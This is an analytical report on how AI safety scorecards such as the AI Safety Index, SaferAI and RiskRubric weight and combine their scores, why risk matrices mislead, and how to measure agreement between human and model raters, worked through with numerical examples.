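Statistical methods derive the weights from the data. Principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation in the grades, would give Current Harms about 14 per cent of the weight in the AI Safety Index and the other domains about 17 or 18 per cent each. Current Harms gets less because its grades correlate least with those in the other domains, which is no reason to think present harm matters less. The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each company the weights that make it look best against its rivals. With no limits on the weights, it would put OpenAI and Google DeepMind level with Anthropic, because it could put all the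 weight on Risk Assessment, where all three have a C+.

The last option is to leave the weights to the reviewers. The Future of Life Institute gives its six domains equal weight but sets no weights within them, and it acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistency. Suppose two reviewers agree that a company deserves a B for its benchmark results and an F for its handling of incidents. If one gives the benchmarks 80 per cent of the weight and the other gives them 40 per cent, their overall grades are 2.4 (a C+) and 1.2 (a D).

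The weights may even vary between companies. The institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped earlier bans on it, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence partnerships. Outsiders can't check whether reviewers counted the other companies' military work without mentioning it.

Discretion has an advantage over a weighted average because it lets reviewers account for one practice undermining another, which a weighted average can't do. Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. Even a good whistleblowing policy does little if the company punishes people who speak up.

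### Ways of combining the scores

The two imaginary companies from the start of the report show how much the combining rule matters. Company A scored 4.0 for testing, 1.0 for protection against theft and 3.5 for incident reporting, which are weighted at 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Company B scored 3.0, 2.5 and 3.0.

| Rule | Company A | Company B | Can strength elsewhere make up for a weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
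| Weighted mean | 3.0 | 2.85 | yes, at a fixed rate |
| Weighted geometric mean | 2.57 | 2.84 | yes, but at a rising price as the weakness gets worse |
| Worst dimension | 1.0 | 2.5 | no |
| No total | three scores | three scores | the reader decides |

Under the weighted mean, the ratio of two weights sets how much a company must gain on one score to make up for a loss on another. A company that loses one point for protection against theft needs 0.6 points more for testing (30 divided by 50), however weak its protection already is. The OECD stresses that weights in an average are trade-offs, although people usually read them as statements of importance. In the AI Safety Index, a point gained in any domain makes up for a point lost in any other. OpenAI could fall from a D+ to an F for Existential Safety and fully offset the loss by raising its Information Sharing grade from B− to A.

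The publisher calculates the geometric mean by raising each score to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. To offset a small further loss in protection, Company A would need a gain in testing about 2.4 times as large, because its protection score is already low. Company B would need a gain 0.72 times as large. The OECD adds that a geometric mean gives a weak performer more reason to fix its worst area, since improvement there raises the total most. However, a zero in any area makes the total zero.

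Scoring by the worst dimension suits cases where one failure is enough to cause a disaster. Many safety policies work this way, requiring stronger safeguards if a system has a dangerous ability in any one domain. Scoring this way is a poor way to track progress because improvements in other dimensions don't change the result, and a scoring error in one dimension can determine the overall score.

A less drastic rule that also prevents compensation is to compare companies in pairs and count the dimensions on which each one leads. This ignores the size of each lead, so a huge advantage on one dimension can't outweigh small disadvantages on several others.

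Publishing the scores without a total avoids all these assumptions. But a buyer who must choose one supplier will still combine the scores, probably without writing down the weights.

### What the publishers chose

SaferAI fixes its weights in advance. Stelling and colleagues gave each of their four dimensions 25 per cent and weighted the 65 criteria by their own judgement of how much each matters for managing risk. They publish the weights, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate the scores. Where a company can reach the same goal by different routes, such as rigorous testing done in-house or by outsiders, SaferAI sometimes counts only the better score. Full compensation between the two scores makes sense there because either route is enough.

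Nested weights like these can obscure how little a single item counts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists SaferAI's weights for that edition. Having an executive risk officer with sufficient resources counted for 17 per cent of a category that made up 20 per cent of governance, which was 25 per cent of the total. The item therefore made up 0.85 per cent of the total, and a company that went from having no such officer to full marks would gain less than one point out of 100.

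Artificial Analysis combines two rates, how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, using a mean that favours refusals because the harms covered are grave. That reason is sensible, but it doesn't determine how much to favour refusals or what kind of mean to use. If refusals counted double, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100 under an ordinary weighted mean but zero under a harmonic mean, which, like the geometric mean, penalises imbalance between the two rates.

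HiveTrace, which ranks filters that screen harmful content, uses the harmonic mean for this purpose. It combines the share of safe content that a filter lets through with the share of harmful content that it catches, then combines the scores of related datasets in the same way. HiveTrace overstates the effect when it describes the weakest dataset as defining the group's score. For example, scores of 0.99 and 0.50 have a harmonic mean of 0.66, which is lower than their average of 0.75 but well above the weaker score.

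The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, rates AI systems from 0 to 100 with RiskRubric. Its scores combine the impact and likelihood of attacks with the rate at which test attacks succeed, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026). The alliance then weights six "pillars". Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, announced these changes:

| Pillar | Old weight | New weight |
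|---|---|---|
| Security | 25% | 20% |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% |
| Transparency | 15% | 16% |
| Safety | 15% | 16% |
| Reputation | 5% | dropped |
| Excessive agency | none | 16% |

Catteddu says reputation was dropped because it mixed up a vendor's track record with the behaviour of its model, which is a good reason. The new pillar covers whether a system stays within its assigned scope, a growing concern as AI agents become more autonomous. The announcement does not explain why security should count for 20 per cent and each other pillar for 16. If a model scores 90 for security, reliability and privacy and 60 for everything else both before and after the change, its total falls from 79.5 to 75.6 although the model is the same. The OECD advises holding weights constant to follow change over time and revising them to set priorities, so readers should not compare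 old and new RiskRubric totals as if they were on one scale.

SecurityBrief US reports that the chief executive of Tumeryk, which sells scores under the new version, helped develop the scoring method. That is another reason to publish the argument for the weights, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

### Weight and influence

A dimension's weight is often a poor guide to how much the dimension affects the result. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who scores academics on publications, teaching and administration, giving each a third of the weight. If the three scores have the same variance, teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and neither correlates with publications, then the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for teaching and administration but only 0.23 for publications. An academic could fairly complain that the dean's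 equal weights favour teaching over research.

A difference in spread has a similar effect. If the three scores are uncorrelated but the variance of the publication scores is seven times that of each of the other two, publications account for 78 per cent of the variance in the totals.

Paruolo and colleagues measure a dimension's influence as the fraction by which the variance of the totals would shrink, on average, if that dimension were held fixed. For a dimension x and a total y, this is Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y). When the relationship is linear, it equals the squared correlation between x and y. They applied the measure to six indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and often found large gaps between the dimensions' stated and actual importance.

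The dean could fix the first problem by giving publications 46 per cent of the weight and the other two 27 per cent each. Most of the real indices could not be fixed this way, because the correlations meant that no set of non-negative weights would produce the importance the developers intended.

The same calculation is possible for the AI Safety Index from its published letter grades, with each domain weighted at 16.7 per cent. The last column shows an older measure, the "effective weight", which is the share of the variance in the totals that comes from each domain.

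| Domain | Squared correlation with total | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Information Sharing | 0.98 | 18.5% |
| Governance | 0.94 | 19.8% |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.92 | 17.5% |
| Existential Safety | 0.90 | 10.7% |
| Risk Assessment | 0.89 | 18.9% |
| Current Harms | 0.67 | 14.6% |

Existential Safety contributes least to the differences between the companies' totals, because six of the nine have an F and the best grade is a D+. Its squared correlation with the total is high only because the same companies lead in every domain. Even if the institute gave Existential Safety no weight, its squared correlation with the total of the other five domains would be 0.87. When domains are this closely correlated, Paruolo and colleagues' measure can't show which of them produce the differences in the totals, and the effective weight is more informative. They object that effective weights can be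 negative and so are not proper shares, but none is negative here.

### Reweighting the AI Safety Index

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with different choices and records what changes. The OECD recommends varying the indicators, the treatment of missing data, the scaling, the weights and the combining rule. Outsiders have only the AI Safety Index's letter grades for each domain, so they can vary only the last three.

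Nine companies make 36 pairs. In 31 of them, one company matches or beats the other in every domain, so no set of weights can reverse their order. Anthropic stays ahead of OpenAI, OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind, and all three ahead of everyone else. The remaining five pairs all involve Meta or xAI, and their order depends on how much weight Current Harms gets. The table below splits the remaining weight equally among the other five domains.

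| Weight of Current Harms | Change in the order |
|---|---|
| below 3% | xAI passes Alibaba Cloud |
| below 11% | xAI passes Z.ai |
| 16.7% (the present weight) | none |
| above 36% | DeepSeek passes xAI |
| above 39% | Alibaba Cloud passes Meta |
| above 44% | Z.ai passes Meta |

Someone who thinks present harms deserve nearly half the weight would therefore rank Z.ai above Meta. Smaller adjustments have little effect. Doubling the weight of any one domain does not change the order, except that doubling Risk Assessment ties xAI with Z.ai.

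Letter grades hide some differences between scores. The institute reports that OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, although it and Anthropic both have a C+, so their scores in that domain differ by less than 0.4 points. Because OpenAI's overall score is 2.28 and Anthropic's is 2.66, Risk Assessment would need at least about 57 per cent of the weight for OpenAI to come first. Rounding matters more near the bottom of the ranking. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud, by 0.88 to 0.87, even though Alibaba Cloud's letters match or beat Z.ai's in every domain. Averaging the letters gives Alibaba Cloud 0.68 and Z.ai 0.57, which would lower both from a D− to an F.

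Changing the combining rule affects the ranking more than changing the weights does. If we grade each company by its worst domain, Anthropic and OpenAI tie at D+, Google DeepMind gets a D, and the other six companies all get an F. Meta, ranked fourth in the index, then ties with Mistral, ranked last. Every company's lowest grade is for Existential Safety, so this rule would rank companies on that domain alone. The geometric mean also gives those six companies zero if an F counts as zero. If we compare two companies by counting the domains on which each leads the other, xAI passes Z.ai by two to one, because the size of Z.ai's lead in Current Harms no longer matters.

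The grades are less stable than the ranking. If Existential Safety had half the weight, Anthropic would still come first, but with a C instead of a C+. The weights therefore matter less for comparing companies than for judging whether a company meets an absolute standard.

### Arithmetic on ordered grades

Letter grades rank companies but don't measure the gaps between them. To average the grades, the institute converts them to the points that American universities use. Most steps are worth 0.3 or 0.4 points, but the step from F to D− is worth 0.7. A company that moves from F to D− therefore gains as much as one that moves from C to B−. The larger first step might be justified if having any safety framework is a major advance on having none, but that is a claim about risk, and university grading conventions provide no evidence for it.

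The spacing between grades can decide which company scores higher. Suppose one company has a C and an F, and another has two Ds. Both average 1.0 on the institute's scale. If every step between neighbouring grades, including pluses and minuses, were equal, the first company would score higher. If a D were worth 1.5 points instead, the second would. All three scales put the grades in the same order, so an average of ordered grades is meaningful only if someone can defend the distances between them.

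With equal weights, these grades give the same ranking under any points that rise with the letters. This is because, when each company's six letters are listed from best to worst, every company matches or beats the one ranked below it at each position. The spacing between letters still affects other results. With equal steps, Z.ai passes Meta when Current Harms has 40 per cent of the weight, rather than 44.

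Tools that rate individual flaws rely on similar arithmetic. Promptfoo makes software for testing AI applications. Its *Risk Scoring* gives a type of flaw 4 points for critical impact, 3 for high, 2 for medium and 1 for low, then adds as many as 4 points according to how often test attacks succeeded. Adding the two assumes that a one-step rise in severity raises risk by the same amount however often attacks succeed. But expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so the effect of each depends on the other. A severe flaw that attackers can exploit half the time causes far more expected harm than one they can almost never exploit, while the gap for a trivial flaw is small. The points also make critical harm four times as bad as low harm, but a leak of private data could be thousands of times as bad as a badly written answer.

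### Cox's results on risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with rows for severity, columns for probability and a priority, such as low, medium or high, in each cell. Many organisations use one to avoid arithmetic on uncertain numbers. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 per cent. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

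In a simple example of a reversal, probability and severity each range from 0 to 1, the size of the risk is their product, and each scale is divided at 0.5. A hazard is rated low if both values fall in the lower half of their scales, medium if only one falls in the upper half, and high if both do. A hazard with a probability of 0.10 and a severity of 0.65 is rated medium, and its risk is 0.065. A hazard with a probability of 0.37 and a severity of 0.38 is rated low, but its risk is 0.14, more than twice as large.

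Cox found that matrices do worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe hazards tend to be rare. If probability and severity added up to 0.75 for every hazard, for example, every "medium" hazard in this matrix would be a smaller risk than every "low" one, and choosing priorities at random would work better than using the matrix. AI hazards may well follow this pattern, since chatbots give bad advice every day but nobody has yet used one to cause a pandemic.

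Cox also proved that every cell in a matrix's lowest-probability column and lowest-severity row must be green if the matrix meets four conditions: it has at least three colours, every red risk is larger than every green one, a gradual rise in probability and severity never moves a risk straight from green to red, and cells covering similar risks get similar colours. Those cells must be green because each includes hazards with almost no probability or almost no severity, and so almost no risk. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the theorem for a general reader. An AI developer whose matrix meets these conditions has to put an unlikely catastrophe in the lowest category, however many people it could kill, unless the developer divides the low probabilities more finely.

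Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that risk matrices have many limitations but argues that they help people hold a productive discussion, which can be more useful than the rating itself. This is a fair defence of using a matrix in a workshop, where participants can challenge a rating that looks wrong, but it doesn't apply to a published score, because readers see only the result.

### When the weights matter

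Weights have little effect when dimensions correlate strongly. Suppose a rubric has six dimensions, all scored in standard units, and every pair correlates at r. If one publisher averages three of the dimensions and another averages the other three, the two averages correlate at 3r / (1 + 2r). That is 0.94 when r is 0.85, the mean correlation in the AI Safety Index, but only 0.43 when r is 0.2.

If the dimensions correlate strongly, changing the weights has little effect on the ranking, but the total contains little more information than any one dimension. If they don't, the total combines different information, but the ranking depends on the weights, which are value judgements on which reasonable people could disagree.

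Five companies appear in both of the main company scorecards, which makes ten pairs. No choice of weights can reverse the order of any pair with the index's letter grades, but some choice of weights can reverse five with SaferAI's four dimensions, which correlate less. Part of the difference arises because letters are coarser than percentages and produce more ties. Some of the reversals would also take extreme weights. For example, Meta passes Anthropic only when risk analysis has more than three-quarters of the total weight.

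Other leads reverse after only a small change in the weights. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34 per cent to 33 on SaferAI's scorecard because of its governance score, and OpenAI moves ahead if the weight on governance falls from 25 per cent to below about 19. Google DeepMind passes Meta if the weight on risk treatment rises above about 32 per cent. SaferAI's stated reasons for its weights don't rule out either change, so readers have little reason to rely on either lead.

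A stable ranking also doesn't prove that the index measures the right thing. The AI Safety Index's five closely correlated domains have 83 per cent of the weight. If they all reflect willingness to disclose, the index is mainly a stable ranking of openness. But correlated domains shouldn't always have their weight cut. The OECD gives the example of two measures of firms' readiness for electronic business, the share that use the internet and the share that have a website. They correlated at 0.88 but may still be different things that both deserve to count. Whether safety frameworks and governance are also different things that both deserve to count depends on what each is supposed to contribute to responsible development, which we can't learn from the correlations.

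The OECD suggests publishing each rank with the range it takes under other plausible choices. SaferAI could then list Anthropic and OpenAI as joint leaders, and the Future of Life Institute could list Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as joint fifth.

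## Measuring whether raters agree

SaferAI rates Anthropic one point above OpenAI. A small change in the weights can reverse that lead, and so might a different pair of scorers. A publisher can measure how much scores depend on the scorer by having two or more people rate the same cases independently and comparing the results.

### Agreement and chance

The simplest comparison is percentage agreement, the share of cases to which both raters give the same rating. Suppose two raters sort 100 AI incidents into low and high risk, and each calls 90 of them low risk:

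| | Second rater: low | Second rater: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: low | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First rater: high | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 84 of the 100 incidents, only slightly more than random labelling can produce. If two people labelled incidents at random and each called 90 per cent of them low risk, they would on average both choose "low" for 81 incidents and "high" for one, and so agree on 82.

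Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the raters' improvement over chance as a share of the largest improvement possible:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the 100 incidents, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If each rater had called 50 incidents low risk and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68.

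Because kappa is so sensitive to how common each rating is, some researchers prefer Gwet's coefficient, which gives a lower estimate of chance agreement when one rating dominates. For these incidents, that estimate is 18 per cent instead of 82, and the resulting coefficient is 0.80. Both coefficients are calculated correctly from the same ratings. But a risk rubric is usually meant to pick out the few serious cases, and 0.80 doesn't show how much the raters disagreed about which those were. At least one rater called 18 of these incidents high risk, but they agreed on only two of the 18.

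Caban examined 55 papers related to testing AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. He chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

### Ordered scales and larger panels

Most rubrics use ordered scores, and a disagreement between C and D is less serious than one between A and F. Ordinary kappa treats the two alike. Weighted kappa counts each disagreement by its size, either as the number of steps between the ratings (linear weighting) or as the square of that number (quadratic weighting):

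κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The choice of weighting can change the result considerably. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of governing AI models after release, from 1 (already in commercial use) to 4 (speculative). A second rater independently rated seven of the 20. They agreed on five and were one step apart on the other two. The published ratings are enough to recalculate kappa:

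| Weighting | Observed disagreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4.29 | 0.53 |
| Linear | 2 | 5.43 | 0.63 |
| Quadratic | 2 | 7.71 | 0.74 |

The observed disagreement is the same in every row because neither difference was larger than one step. Random pairing would produce some two-step differences, and squaring gives those more weight, so the same ratings score higher relative to chance. Ansari chose quadratic weighting before comparing the ratings, so it could not have been picked afterwards for giving the most flattering figure. With only seven cases, one changed rating would move the result by about 0.13, and Ansari advises against reading much into the result.

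Krippendorff's alpha also divides observed disagreement by expected disagreement, but it calculates the expected disagreement from all the raters' pooled scores. It can handle any number of raters, missing ratings, and ordered or unordered scales. For the 100 incidents, alpha is 0.12, almost the same as kappa.

The two coefficients differ more when one rater is stricter than another. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, Cohen's kappa is 0, because they never agree and raters with those habits wouldn't agree by chance either. Alpha is close to −1, because the raters disagree about every answer, while two scores drawn at random from the pool would match about half the time. A negative alpha may therefore mean only that the raters use different parts of the scale, not that they put the cases in opposite orders.

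The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the cases:

ICC = V(cases) / (V(cases) + V(raters) + V(error))

V(raters) is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others. This version measures absolute agreement. Another version leaves out V(raters) and measures consistency. Consistency is enough for a ranking if the same people rate every company, because a strict rater lowers every score equally. A publisher that awards letter grades against fixed standards needs absolute agreement.

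| Kind of rating | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two fixed raters, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Two fixed raters, ordered categories | weighted kappa |
| Three or more raters, or missing ratings | Krippendorff's alpha, with weights that suit the scale |
| Numerical scores, with every rater scoring every case | ICC |

There is no agreed minimum for inter-rater reliability. Krippendorff regards an alpha of 0.80 as enough for firm conclusions and 0.667 as enough for tentative ones. On a popular scale by Landis and Koch, a kappa above 0.61 is "substantial", but Caban points out that they devised the scale for behavioural science and it has no special authority for AI. He proposes at least 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 where the score determines whether a company may release a system.

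### Judging harm and checking facts

Raters seem to find it much harder to agree on how harmful something is than on what a document contains. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 language model answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then worked alone, using eight five-point scales with a written description of every point. For the severity of potential harm, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater was 0.186, so less than a fifth of the variance in ratings reflected differences between the answers. None of the eight scales had an ICC above 0.295.

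The low figures may partly reflect how similar the answers were. The ICC falls when cases are alike, just as kappa falls when nearly every incident is low risk. One psychiatrist's average for severity was 4.73 out of 5, which leaves little room for variation. Ratings were typically only about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average, and measured agreement might have been higher if the set had included some terrible answers. Still, disagreement was greatest for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where a mistake could do the most damage. Psychiatrists also disagree about real patients. Jafari and colleagues note that field trials of the profession's diagnostic manual produced kappas from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

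Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave annotators a more concrete task in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* Sixteen annotators scored how fully developers and outside researchers report tests for seven social impacts, including bias and environmental harm. A report scored 0 if it didn't mention a test, 1 if it made a vague claim such as "We check for X", 2 if it gave a concrete result without a full method, and 3 if a reader could understand or repeat the test. Two annotators independently scored each of 390 items. Their scores matched on 85.4 per cent of the items and differed by more than one point on 3.8 per cent.

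A third approach is to break a judgment of harm into narrower questions. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) tested the Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which extends the scale that security teams use for software flaws. Eight participants from universities and industry each rated 15 of 25 threats. They answered 21 questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated a score and a severity band from the answers.

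All these studies reported Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scales. Caban's paper also reports two results for unordered categories. They come from a check in which he and three language models independently answered the same questions about the 55 papers.

| What the raters judged | Raters | Cases | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer makes the AI's limits clear (Jafari and colleagues) | 3 | 360 | −0.20 |
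| Severity of potential harm (Jafari and colleagues) | 3 | 360 | 0.00 |
| Whether a paper's agreement measure suits its design (Caban) | 4 | 55 | 0.54 |
| Detail in reports published with a model (Reuel and colleagues) | 2 per item | 140 | 0.75 |
| Severity band of a threat, calculated from 21 answers (Aviv and colleagues) | 8 | 25 | 0.80 |
| Detail in later reports (Reuel and colleagues) | 2 per item | 250 | 0.83 |
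| Which agreement measure a paper reports (Caban) | 4 | 55 | 0.83 |

The cases and scales differ, so small gaps between the rows mean little. Caban's two results are the fairest comparison because the same raters read the same papers. They agreed when they only had to find something in the text, but much less when they had to decide whether a method was appropriate. Whether a statement appears in a document has a right answer, but raters judging severity also have to decide what counts as severe, and they bring their own standards to that.

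The AIVSS result is promising but less certain than it looks. The 95 per cent interval around its alpha runs from 0.52 to 0.98. Gwet's coefficient for the same bands was 0.984, which differs from alpha because the two coefficients allow for chance agreement differently, as with the 100 incidents. The bands are also wide, so participants could answer several questions differently and still reach the same band. Aviv and colleagues report agreement only for the bands, not for the 21 questions.

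But concrete criteria can raise agreement by replacing the question that matters with one that is easier to answer. Reuel and colleagues scored whether a report described a test, not whether the test was good, so a full account of a bad test would earn a 3.

### How many raters a score needs

Averaging several raters' scores cancels out some of their individual errors. If one rater has a reliability of r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

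Rₖ = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For three psychiatrists rating severity, this is 3 × 0.186 / (1 + 2 × 0.186), or 0.41, which matches the figure that Jafari and colleagues calculated for the average. Rearranging the formula gives the number of raters needed to reach a target R:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

With r at 0.186 and a target of 0.80, k is 17.5, so a publisher would need 18 psychiatrists.

| Reliability of one rater | Average of 3 | Average of 7 | Raters needed for 0.80 |
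|---|---|---|---|
| 0.087 (lowest of the eight mental-health scales) | 0.22 | 0.40 | 42 |
| 0.186 (severity) | 0.41 | 0.62 | 18 |
| 0.295 (highest of the eight) | 0.56 | 0.75 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 2 |

Improving the questions may be cheaper than hiring 18 psychiatrists to score each answer. If clearer criteria raised one rater's reliability from 0.186 to 0.50, four raters would be enough.

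The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. It can't correct a mistake they all make. Niu, Bradley and colleagues warn in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* that raters can be highly consistent while sharing the same bias.

### Disagreement on principle

A large enough panel would produce a stable average, but that average might not match anyone's standard. When Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists, each described a different approach. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another cared most whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could fail. The third stressed cultural context and how little information a model has about its user.

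The clearest conflict was over whether an answer conveyed the AI's limits. The third psychiatrist gave a high score only if the model explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. The first was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The third gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the first gave a 4, a pattern too regular to come from careless rating.

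Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such disagreements and that averaging hides them. Their evidence for principled disagreement on the other scales is weaker. They chose three psychiatrists with different backgrounds and interviewed them after the rating, when people may give neater reasons for their scores than they had at the time. They also describe 5 as the best score on every scale but later treat high scores for severity and likelihood as signs of more harm, so it is unclear whether the third psychiatrist, who gave the highest scores on both, thought the answers unusually safe or unusually dangerous.

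The publisher could partly resolve even the dispute over the AI's limits by replacing the scale with two questions: does the answer state that it comes from an AI, and does it suggest professional help? The psychiatrists would probably agree on both. The publisher would then have to decide how much each should count, and readers could see and challenge that decision.

When a question can't be split so neatly, a publisher can report the spread of the ratings as well as the average. Scores of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as scores of 1, 3 and 5, but a hospital choosing a chatbot can see from the second set that at least one expert thinks the answer is very bad.

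### Company grades near a boundary

The Future of Life Institute assigned the AI Safety Index's domains to seven reviewers by expertise, so not all of them graded every domain. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate an ICC or any other measure of agreement. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of seven reviewers' grades reaches a reliability of 0.80 if a single reviewer's reliability is at least 0.36. If only three reviewers graded a domain, a single reviewer's reliability would have to be at least 0.57.

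Rater error matters most near the boundaries between letters, and five of the nine companies are within 0.05 points of one:

| Company | Overall score | Grade | Nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 0.04 below a B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 0.02 below a C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 0.01 above the lowest C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 0.02 above the lowest D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.05 below a D− |

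OpenAI would have received a C+ if reviewers had raised a few of its grades by one step, such as from C to C+. Two of 24 grades would have been enough if four reviewers graded each domain, or about three of 42 if all seven graded every domain. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so the 0.02-point shortfall also accounts for the decline that the institute reports. The panel gained a new member between the editions, and a slightly stricter panel could have caused the same drop without any change at OpenAI.

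Suppose that four reviewers grade each domain and that their grades for a company typically differ from the average by 0.7 points, or about two steps. If those differences are independent, the standard error of the company's overall score is 0.7 / √24, or 0.14. If all suitable experts would give OpenAI an average of 2.28, a new panel would still give it a C+ or better about 44 per cent of the time. If each reviewer's difference from the average for OpenAI were the same in every domain, the standard error would rise to 0.35.

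A reliability coefficient would not reveal this problem. The nine overall scores are so far apart that, with a standard error of 0.14, their reliability would be about 0.97. That is excellent for separating Anthropic from Mistral, but OpenAI's letter grade would be no more certain. The institute could help readers more by publishing the range or standard deviation of the grades for each company and domain, without naming reviewers.

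If the same reviewers grade all nine companies in a domain, a strict group lowers every company's grade but leaves their ranking roughly unchanged. However, it can make one domain look worse than another. Existential Safety has the lowest grades, and without the individual scores, outsiders can't tell how much of that is due to the reviewers who chose to, or had to, grade it.

A method called many-facet Rasch modelling could separate the two. Niu and colleagues give its basic equation, which would read like this for company grades:

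ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − C − Fₖ

- Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁ is the odds of a company getting grade k rather than the grade just below it.
- B is how good the company's practices are.
- D is how hard it is to get high grades in the domain.
- C is how strict the reviewer is.
- Fₖ is how hard it is to reach grade k from the grade below.

A company with a 50 per cent chance of the higher grade from one reviewer has a 27 per cent chance from a reviewer who is one unit stricter. The model estimates each reviewer's strictness and can adjust for it. This works only if some reviewers grade more than one domain, because otherwise low grades could come from either a strict reviewer or a hard domain. With seven reviewers and nine companies, the adjustments would be rough.

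SaferAI's scorers worked more openly but did not measure their agreement either. Four researchers scored and reviewed the safety frameworks, revising the scores until few disagreements remained. Stelling and colleagues report no agreement coefficient, and the final consensus can't replace one, because people who have discussed a score no longer rate it independently.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between "partially addressed" (25 per cent) and "moderately addressed" (50 per cent) is not always sharp. A criterion of average weight contributes one sixty-fifth of the total, so moving it across that line changes the total by about 0.4 points. Three such decisions could close the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. SaferAI publishes quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so a second team could score a random sample of the criteria without seeing the original scores, then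 calculate a weighted kappa to measure agreement.

### AI models as raters

Language models already grade many of the safety benchmarks that rubrics rely on, because they are cheap and can read thousands of answers. A publisher can test these models with the same agreement coefficients, but two mistakes are easy to make.

It is a mistake to treat repeated runs of one model as separate raters, because they show only whether the model is consistent with itself. Four of the 55 papers Caban examined did this by applying a coefficient meant for different raters to repeated runs of one model. When the models in Caban's check identified a paper's agreement measure, they gave the same answer across five runs 95 to 100 per cent of the time, but another rater might still have disagreed with them.

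Models can also agree with one another and still be wrong, because they can share a bias. Suppose that each model's score is the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias that all the models share and some random error of its own, and that the three parts have equal variance. Any two models' scores then correlate at 0.67. The average of a very large number of models would have a reliability close to 1, but its correlation with true quality could never exceed 0.71, because half of its variance would come from the shared bias. For example, if every model favors long answers, adding more models makes the average favor them more consistently.

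Comparing models with people is a better check. Caban cites a preprint in which Gurram compared several automatic graders with two human annotators. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. Against the human ratings, GPT-4o mini alone reached 0.567, a group of three models reached 0.432, and a program that searched for set phrases reached 0.049, hardly better than chance. Adding judges therefore doesn't necessarily help. GPT-4o mini is old and small by current standards, so newer models may do better.

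Caban recommends panels of models from different developers. He is most concerned about tests in which one company's models write the tasks, play the user and grade the results, because the same bias could affect every stage. A mixed panel reduces that risk, but models from different companies are often trained on similar text and may still share some biases. People also need to rate a sample of the same cases without seeing the models' scores.

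It also helps to ask a model to quote the passage behind each rating. Caban did this and used a program to search the papers for the quotations. Between 8 and 10 per cent of the quotations did not appear in the papers. Some of those ratings may still have been correct, but anyone checking them would have had to read the paper again.

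## Tracing a score back to its evidence

Raters who agree completely will still give a misleading grade if their evidence is wrong, out of date or incomplete. A reader can check for this by choosing one grade, listing the evidence behind it and tracing each item back to the person or program that made the original observation.

### Grading a piece of evidence

Five questions help to show how much an item can support:

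1. Who produced it? A company that reports on itself knows the most, but it also gains the most from a good result.
2. Can an outsider check it? If a tester publishes its prompts and the models' answers, anyone can repeat the scoring. Nobody outside a company can do that with a sentence in its survey response.
3. How direct is it? If the claim is that a company tests its models before release, the test results are direct evidence and a policy that promises testing is indirect.
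4. How old is it, and does it concern the same model?
5. What does the publisher assume when the item is missing?

Recording the answers separately is better than averaging them, because in an average a recent press release could score as well as an older audit.

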